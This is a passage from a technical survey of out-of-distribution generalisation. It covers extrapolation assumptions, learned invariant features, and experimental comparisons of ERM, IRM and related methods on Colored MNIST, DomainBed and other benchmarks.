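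Weighted sums of a fixed list of functions meet the second assumption if the second-moment matrix of these functions is positive definite in training. Distinct monomials up to a fixed degree usually satisfy this condition, but the Kronecker features do not because they contain duplicates. The training inputs must also vary enough. If x only takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in training, adding x³ − x to a cubic predictor does not change any training prediction but raises the prediction at x = 10 by 990.

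If the class contains all continuous functions, extrapolation is impossible. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. For any predictor, some continuous f fits the training distribution perfectly and then moves arbitrarily far from that predictor beyond 1. An intervention that sets X = 2 can therefore make the predictor's risk exceed the best attainable worst-case risk by any chosen amount. This holds even if the learner knows f exactly inside the training range.

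Some of the earlier worst-case results have the same gap. Kühne and colleagues note that interventions can move the features outside the range of the training data, and that learning their predictors there requires extrapolation assumptions that their paper does not address.

A limit on the slope of f permits an approximate guarantee. Let K be the largest slope, δ the greatest distance from a new input to the training range, and σ² the noise variance. If at least one intervention makes X independent of the hidden causes, a predictor in the class that equals f on the training range has a worst-case risk within

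4·δ²·K² + 4·δ·K·σ

of the best possible. With K = 2 and σ = 1, this is 0.44 for δ = 0.05 but 8 for δ = 0.5. Unlabelled inputs from a known target would show how large δ is there, but K still has to come from knowledge of the subject.

Knowing that f is linear is not always enough either. Suppose an intervention acts on a recorded variable A, such as a machine setting, and A affects X through an unknown continuous function g. If someone sets A outside its training range, the learner cannot tell from the training data how far X will move. When hidden causes affect both X and Y, the best predictor depends on this distance, so the learner cannot identify that predictor. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that anchor regression extends to nonlinear problems only under strong assumptions.

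#### Choosing the class

Training data may also fail to show which class of functions is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9 on inputs between −π and π. The two differ by less than 0.01 there, and models trained on them had indistinguishable training losses. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A learner that assumes a polynomial and one that assumes a periodic function can therefore both fit the data but disagree almost everywhere outside that range.

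Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, assumes that f continues as a straight line beyond a chosen interval. It fits a flexible curve inside the interval and uses the slope at each end to extend it. This avoids the rapid growth of high-degree polynomials, but the straight line is still an assumption about inputs the learner has not seen.

The noise can sometimes provide information about f outside the training range. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review, describes engression, a method for models that add noise to X before applying f, as in Y = f(X + noise). If X reaches 1 and the noise reaches 0.5, some training labels come from f at 1.5. The existing identification proof covers a single feature and would not apply if the noise were added to f(X) instead.

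#### Very smooth functions

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove rates for extrapolating holomorphic functions, which can be written as a convergent power series around every point. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each feature, and the test inputs can have any distribution within a larger box from −ω to ω. The same guarantee holds for all these distributions, including those with no inputs in the training range.

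How large the box can be depends on how smooth the function is. Give each feature i a number b_i that is larger when the function is less smooth in that feature. With m examples and no noise, the largest error shrinks like log⁴(m)/m if the b_i decay fast enough and

(b_1 + b_2 + …)·(r³ − 1) < h, where r = ω + √(ω² − 1)

and h is a fixed budget that belongs to the class of functions. For ω = 1.1, the sum of the b_i must be below about 0.36·h, and for ω = 2, below about 0.02·h. The number r is also the rate at which Chebyshev polynomials grow outside the training range, so the condition requires the function to be smooth enough to offset that growth. Adcock and colleagues prove similar rates for suitably constructed neural networks.

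In problems with few features, avoiding instability greatly slows convergence. With very many features of increasing smoothness, convergence is already slow inside the training range, and extrapolating to a moderately larger box need not worsen the order of the rate. These results assume that the same function links inputs to outputs in training and at test time. They extend the guarantees for covariate shift but do not help a learner recognise spurious features.

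### Learned and selected nonlinear features

The Kronecker lift fixes its nonlinear features in advance, whereas Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) learn them from data in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*. They assume that some unknown representation φ*(X) and the label follow a linear causal model, to which each environment adds a random shift. They learn a representation φ from all the training environments using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs its input.

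The learned representation φ can differ from φ* by an invertible affine transformation, φ(X) = A·φ*(X) + c, because a linear predictor on top can undo the matrix A and centring the data removes c. Sola and colleagues cite conditions that guarantee recovery of φ* up to such a transformation, including those in a 2023 result that covers polynomial mixing.

The second step fits a linear predictor that minimises

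R_0 + γ·( average training risk − R_0 )

where R_0 is the risk in a reference environment without shifts and γ sets the strength of protection. This expression equals the largest risk over a family of new shifts whose possible size and direction depend on γ and the shifts seen in training. As in anchor regression, the guarantee covers bounded shifts and does not require the learner to identify the causal weights. Sola and colleagues believe it is the first such guarantee for nonlinear causal models.

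The guarantee assumes that φ is exactly right up to the linear transformation, including for inputs in the new environment. A network trained on finite data may approximate such a representation closely within the training range but be wrong outside it. φ then has the same extrapolation problem that Christiansen and colleagues describe for f.

If the learner observes the causal features separately, it can select among them and fit a flexible function to the ones it keeps. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves that neural networks can estimate the invariant function efficiently in this setting, without assuming it is a polynomial. As in the linear case, the main condition is that the environments differ enough to rule out misleading sets of features.

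*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) combines selection with a smaller lift. It replaces each feature with four sine and cosine functions of that feature, so the number of terms grows only in proportion to n. Six features become 24 terms, and ten would become 40, compared with 65 monomials for degree 2. Because the lift leaves out products of different features, the method cannot represent an effect that depends on such a product. In one simulation it uses five environments for six features, whereas general position for 24 scrambled features would require 48.

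A learner with enough environments and examples may still need too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples. They prove that any efficient algorithm that reliably finds this direction would contradict a hardness assumption about recovering sparse signals. This barrier exists even before a lift multiplies the number of features.

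## What experiments have measured

The worst-case guarantees cover every environment in E_all, but experiments can measure risk only in environments with labelled data. The largest measured risk is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case risk. In the running example, ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) has a risk of at most 0.56 at a = 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, well below the invariant predictor's 1, but its risk at a = −1 is 3.12.

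Sampling error makes even the lower bound approximate. If a classifier's true error rate is 30% in each of 50 environments, and each environment is tested with 500 examples, the highest measured error rate will typically be about 35%.

Sometimes a few measurements do determine the worst case. In the original Colored MNIST, environments differ only in β, the share of pictures whose colour disagrees with the label. A classifier's error is

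(1 − β)·(error when colour and label agree) + β·(error when they disagree)

The error rate is linear in β, so it is largest at one end of the range, and two measured error rates determine all the others.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms can change to infer a classifier's worst-case error. The method fits a neural model of the data and looks for the allowed change that gives the classifier the highest error. On Colored MNIST, the inferred worst-case error was close to 1 for a classifier that relied on colour, and about 0.25 after training against such changes. The second figure matches the 25% of labels that are randomly flipped in the standard version of the dataset. A change that the diagram rules out could still produce a higher error.

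### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues compared ERM and IRM on four versions of this data set in 2020. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and each picture is red or green. Colour is associated with the label in a different way in each version:

- **Anti-causal** (the original): the colour copies the label, with an error rate of 10% and 20% in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.
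- **Confounded:** the colour records whether the label was flipped, with the same three error rates.
- **Hybrid:** the colour follows the anti-causal rule for 80% of pictures and the confounded rule for the rest.
- **Covariate shift:** no labels are flipped and colours are random, but selection keeps mostly pictures whose colour matches the label in training, and mostly mismatched ones in the test.

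The table gives the average error in the reversed test environment over ten trials, in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Training pictures | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.27 / 42.84 | 78.04 / 77.12 | 65.21 / 65.60 | 65.38 / 66.98 |
| 5,000 | 23.91 / 28.85 | 75.23 / 74.89 | 67.91 / 67.59 | 62.92 / 61.09 |
| 10,000 | 15.80 / 14.80 | 74.68 / 60.42 | 66.92 / 59.26 | 62.08 / 51.46 |
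| 30,000 | 9.86 / 11.20 | 69.87 / 49.61 | 67.32 / 47.01 | 60.48 / 34.96 |
| 60,000 | 8.15 / 9.62 | 71.96 / 32.78 | 67.62 / 44.92 | 59.70 / 32.80 |

Under covariate shift, both methods improve steadily with more data, and neither is consistently better. With 1,000 pictures, ERM is wrong almost half the time, even though the right label for each picture is the same in every environment. More data removes most of this error, as one would expect if the network relies on colour only because it has seen too few digits.

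In the other three versions, ERM stays well above 50% error however much data it gets. IRM does much better with 60,000 pictures, but its advantage is negligible up to 5,000. In the anti-causal version, the gap is 0.9 percentage points at 1,000 pictures, about the size of the standard errors, and 39 points at 60,000. The best classifier that ignores colour would have 25% error in these three versions, so IRM's error is still noticeably higher than the invariant predictor's.

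IRM did worst on the confounded version, where its 44.92% error was only slightly better than guessing. Flips are about equally common for both labels in that version, so colour carries almost no information about the label unless it is combined with the digit. A classifier that recognises the digit and reverses its answer when the colour indicates a flip errs on 10% and 20% of the pictures in the two training environments, but on 90% of the test pictures. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding may simply require more samples.

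The range of penalty weights tested probably favoured IRM. Ahuja and colleagues chose the weight by performance on held-out training data, which rewards the use of colour. But all four candidates lay between 10,000 and 100,000, so they could not have chosen a weak penalty that would have made IRM behave like ERM.

### A rerun in which IRM did worse

Zheng and Teng (2026) repeated the anti-causal test in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* and found the opposite ranking. The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates, in percent. The first three columns are for training at β = 0.1 and 0.2, as before, and the last is for training at 0.1 and 0.5.

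| Classifier | Error at β = 0.1 | Error at β = 0.2 | Error at β = 0.9 | Error at β = 0.9, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.4 | 20.8 | 71.7 | 50.5 |
| IRM | 14.8 | 17.9 | 84.8 | 42.6 |
| ERM on grey pictures | 35.4 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 10 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Digit alone, ideal (calculated) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

ERM's error of 71.7% is close to the earlier 71.96%, but IRM's is 84.8%, compared with 32.78% earlier. IRM's three error rates are close to those of a classifier that uses only colour, which suggests that the penalty had little effect in this run. A second version of IRM in the same comparison had 57.2% error at β = 0.9, but its error was also above 40% in both training environments.

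The counterexample of Kamath and colleagues does not explain the failure. It uses 10% label noise, which allows a bad predictor to satisfy the gradient constraint. With the 25% noise used here, their equations for squared error have only two solutions, the invariant predictor and the one that always outputs 0. Tuning or optimisation is a more likely cause. Together, the two experiments show that a result for "IRM" may depend heavily on how the model was trained.

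Raising β to 0.5 in the second training environment helped both methods. Zheng and Teng conclude that larger differences between training environments make it easier to learn an invariant predictor. But they kept β at 0.1 in the first environment and only raised it in the second, so a larger difference always came with a weaker average link between colour and label, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

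With training at 0.1 and 0.5, colour matches the label 70% of the time on average and the digit matches it 75%. Given unlimited data, ERM would therefore follow the digit whenever the two disagree, and its error would be 25% everywhere. The measured error of 50.5% must come partly from limited data or the training procedure. Even the network trained on grey pictures had about 35% error, ten points above the ideal 25%.

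The choice of added training environments matters more than their number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a third training environment to the usual two. When the added environment linked colour to the label in the usual direction but more weakly, accuracy in the unseen environment, where the link is reversed, stayed far below the median across environments. When the added environment also reversed the link, most of the gap disappeared. A benchmark score for the "unseen" environment therefore depends on whether training already contains a reversal.

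Zhou and colleagues found that ERM's disadvantage on Colored MNIST shrinks with more data. With 500 pictures, accuracy in the shifted environment was 69% for ERM, 72% for IRM and 82% for a network trained on grey pictures. With 2,000, it was 90%, 91% and 93%. No classifier that ignores colour could reach 93% if a quarter of the labels were flipped, so the digits in this version must determine the label much more reliably. That makes it closer to the covariate-shift version, where ERM also improved with more data, which may be why the result seems to contradict those from 2020.

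### Regression with known weights

The simulated regressions of Ahuja and colleagues, whose results for 2,000 samples appeared earlier, measure the squared distance from the invariant weights, not the risk in a new environment. The smaller samples show a different pattern:

| Samples | Confounded, ERM | Confounded, IRM | Hybrid, ERM | Hybrid, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.48 | 0.59 | 1.81 | 1.13 |
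| 200 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

In the confounded case, IRM is much closer than ERM to the invariant weights with 50 samples, but it no longer has an advantage with 500. Ahuja and colleagues explain that ERM's bias is very small in this simulation even with unlimited data, so IRM has little to correct.

That leaves the early advantage unexplained. It may have little to do with invariance. ERM used ordinary least squares, which is unstable with ten features and 50 samples, while IRM used a fixed number of small gradient steps, which can keep the weights from growing too large. IRM was also slightly ahead at 50 samples under covariate shift (0.57 against 0.65), where there is no spurious feature to remove. A comparison with ridge regression, which explicitly shrinks the weights, could test this explanation.

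### An opponent in a light tunnel

In the tests so far, the experimenters fixed the test environment in advance. Kühne and colleagues instead let a simulated opponent choose it after seeing the predictor. They used a light tunnel, a physical device in which a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue settings shines past three pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors. The label Y is 1 if the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The predictor can use the three lamp settings and the readings of the second and third sensor pairs.

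After recording Y, the team used its value to set an extra infrared lamp and a polarising filter near the third pair. The relationship between Y and these settings differed between environments, so the third pair's readings were spurious features. In training, a high infrared reading from that pair was associated with Y = 1. The team collected 10,000 observations in each of three training environments.

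The opponent tried to minimize the average prediction, as a customer might seek a low insurance premium. It could choose among the nearest 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 of 49 environments, ordered by distance from a reference environment. It estimated the average prediction in each one from 500 observations, and the team measured the squared error on 500 others.

| Features used | What happened |
|---|---|
| All seven | The opponent could lower the average prediction, and with many choices the error was the highest of all |
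| Lamp settings only | Stable, but less accurate than predictors that also used the second sensor pair |
| Lamp settings and second sensor pair | Stable, with the lowest error once the opponent had at least five choices |

Stabilised classification also selected the third set. This method adapts Pfister and colleagues' averaging over subsets to classification, and here only one subset passed the tests for invariance and prediction. It did not need a causal graph, which was an advantage here. Kühne and colleagues first inferred a graph from the tunnel's documentation, and in that graph the stable blanket contained only the lamp settings. Statistical tests rejected some of the independencies implied by the graph, and the team suspects that a hidden influence, such as background light, affects all the sensors. Adding this influence to the graph brings the second sensor pair into the stable blanket.

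The experiment is a milder test than its 49 environments suggest, because the opponent could choose only 24 of them. The other 25 all reverse the training pattern for the extra lamp, the filter or both. Only five of the 24 contain a reversal, and all five use the weakest of six intensities. The opponent also minimised the average prediction rather than the accuracy, so the measured error may not be the highest even among those 24.

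All 49 environments used the same lamp settings and labels, so a predictor based only on the lamp settings had to give identical predictions in each one. The test shows the effect of manipulating the third sensor pair, but not of moving the lamp settings outside their training range.

Kühne and colleagues ran simulations in which a neural network chose the interventions. The predictor that used all features did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as the interventions became stronger, and more training data did not reliably help. In a linear simulation, the predictors based on the causal parents and on the stable blanket both had constant error, and the stable blanket predictor's error was lower.

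In a nonlinear simulation, both errors rose slightly. For the causal parents, the whole increase came from the opponent moving the inputs to places where the fitted function was inaccurate. For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase came from the opponent moving the data to values where the features are less informative about Y, which is possible because the variance of Y given those features is not constant.

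### DomainBed and better-tuned ERM

Natural data sets rarely come with a known causal structure, so researchers usually train on all but one domain and measure accuracy on the one left out. DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, standardised this procedure for seven image data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Their carefully tuned ERM outperformed all previously published results, and under equal conditions no algorithm beat it by a significant margin. They did not rule out that specialised methods could improve with similar care.

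In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned ERM further by training for longer, using the validation data in a final round of training, averaging the network's weights during training and starting from better pretrained weights. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five DomainBed data sets for an older type of image network (ResNet-50) and a newer one (ViT-B).

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
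|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| CORAL, which matches feature distributions across domains | 64.5 | – |
| MIRO, which keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 68.1 | – |
| ERM++ | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| MIRO combined with ERM++ | 69.4 | – |

With ViT-B, ordinary ERM and ERM++ differ by 17.5 points, far more than most specialised methods differ from each other. On pictures from wildlife cameras, ordinary ERM got 35.3% right and ERM++ got 67.4%. Some of the difference comes from the starting weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. With ResNet-50, MIRO with weight averaging did better than ERM++ on the wildlife pictures (52.9% against 51.2%) and on one other data set.

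*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights may leak information about the test domains, so these domains may not really be unseen. For example, sketches are not a new environment for a network pretrained on millions of them, even if researchers withhold sketches from the last stage of training.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues examined how much of recent methods' performance comes from pretraining (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, 2024). Using CLIP-type models, they measured how closely each test picture matched the name of its class before any further training. This score predicted the final accuracy well. Accuracy was nearly perfect for pictures with high scores and could be almost zero for those with low scores.

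They then split five DomainBed data sets by this score. On the well-matched pictures, some methods beat a model trained on the target domain. On the poorly matched ones, every method performed poorly, and a recent method, CLIPood, did slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Some low-scoring pictures may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so not all of these errors are necessarily failures to generalise. Still, the split shows that a high average can hide a group of inputs on which further training helps little.

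### Whether the benchmarks contain reversals

ERM's success on DomainBed would contradict the theory only if the data sets contained features whose relation to the label changes substantially, which seems unlikely for most of them. A dog in a photograph and a dog in a sketch have the same label, which fits the view of Zhu and colleagues that most image benchmarks have a single best classifier. Ahuja and colleagues likewise suggest that many of DomainBed's data sets are close to covariate shift. They add that photographs and sketches may have so little in common, even in the right representation, that IRM gains nothing from comparing the domains.

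Results on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, support this view. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of a large CLIP model and got 98.6% average accuracy on the held-out styles, the same as the best specialised method they cite. Giving the classifier each image's style as an input made no difference. Since the average error over the four styles is 1.4%, the error on any one style is at most 5.6%. ERM therefore comes close to solving the min-max problem for these four environments, which have no reversal to overcome.

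Colored MNIST is one of DomainBed's seven data sets and contains a reversal, but it is not among the five used to evaluate ERM++. In Zheng and Teng's rerun, ERM++ had 72.7% error in the reversed environment, compared with 71.7% for ordinary ERM, so the better tuning that helped so much on natural images did not help here.

Averages over domains are also a poor guide to the worst case. A more suitable measure exists for the Amazon reviews from which Zhu and colleagues predicted star ratings, with each reviewer as an environment. Besides average accuracy, researchers report the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which about one reviewer in ten falls below. The results for new reviewers are as follows:

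| Language model and method | Average accuracy (%) | 10th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, ERM | 72.0 | 54.2 |
| DistilBERT, group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| DistilBERT, IRM | 70.3 | 52.4 |
| nomic-embed, ERM | 72.2 | 55.1 |
| nomic-embed, ERM with 20 other reviews by the same person | 73.4 | 56.4 |

Group DRO and IRM lowered both the average and the 10th percentile, although group DRO is designed to protect the worst environments. The differences at the 10th percentile are small compared with the variation between runs, which is about 0.8 points. But ERM's 10th-percentile accuracy is about 18 points below its average, and none of these methods closes that gap. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, for example if some reviewers' star ratings have little to do with what they write. These figures are not enough to distinguish such reviewers from those for whom a better predictor exists.

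### Unlabelled target data in practice

In the last row of the table, the model has access to unlabelled text from the new reviewer. The gain is modest, but at the 10th percentile it is 1.3 points, at least as large as the gain in average accuracy. This could not be inferred from the average alone.

In the ERM++ comparison, UniDG, which updates the model with data from the test domain, averaged 78.6% with ViT-B, the same as ERM++, which uses no test data. UniDG was about four points better on one data set and five points worse on the wildlife-camera data. Good starting weights and careful training can therefore help as much as access to the target inputs, at least on benchmarks where the labelling rule hardly changes.

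Datasets with spurious features are a harder test for adaptation methods. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on Waterbirds, CelebA (portraits of celebrities) and Colored MNIST, with very few unlabelled target examples. Most established methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM, which does not use the target data. Methods that match input distributions can align the background or colour instead of the object. Methods that train on their own predicted labels for the target data can also fail, because a spurious feature makes the first predictions wrong and further training reinforces the errors.

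In the anti-causal version of Colored MNIST, the colour matches the digit's class in 70% and 65% of the pictures in the two training sets, but in only 30% of the test pictures. A learner can tell that something has changed by comparing the training and test inputs. If it also knows the noise rate, and that only the colour can change, it can calculate that β is 0.9. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether the colour or the digits have reversed, as in the earlier example with shape and colour.

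The method proposed in the 2026 work trains against a range of possible target distributions rather than trying to match input distributions. It improved target accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Because the method uses both robust training and unlabelled target inputs, the comparison with ERM does not show how much each contributed.
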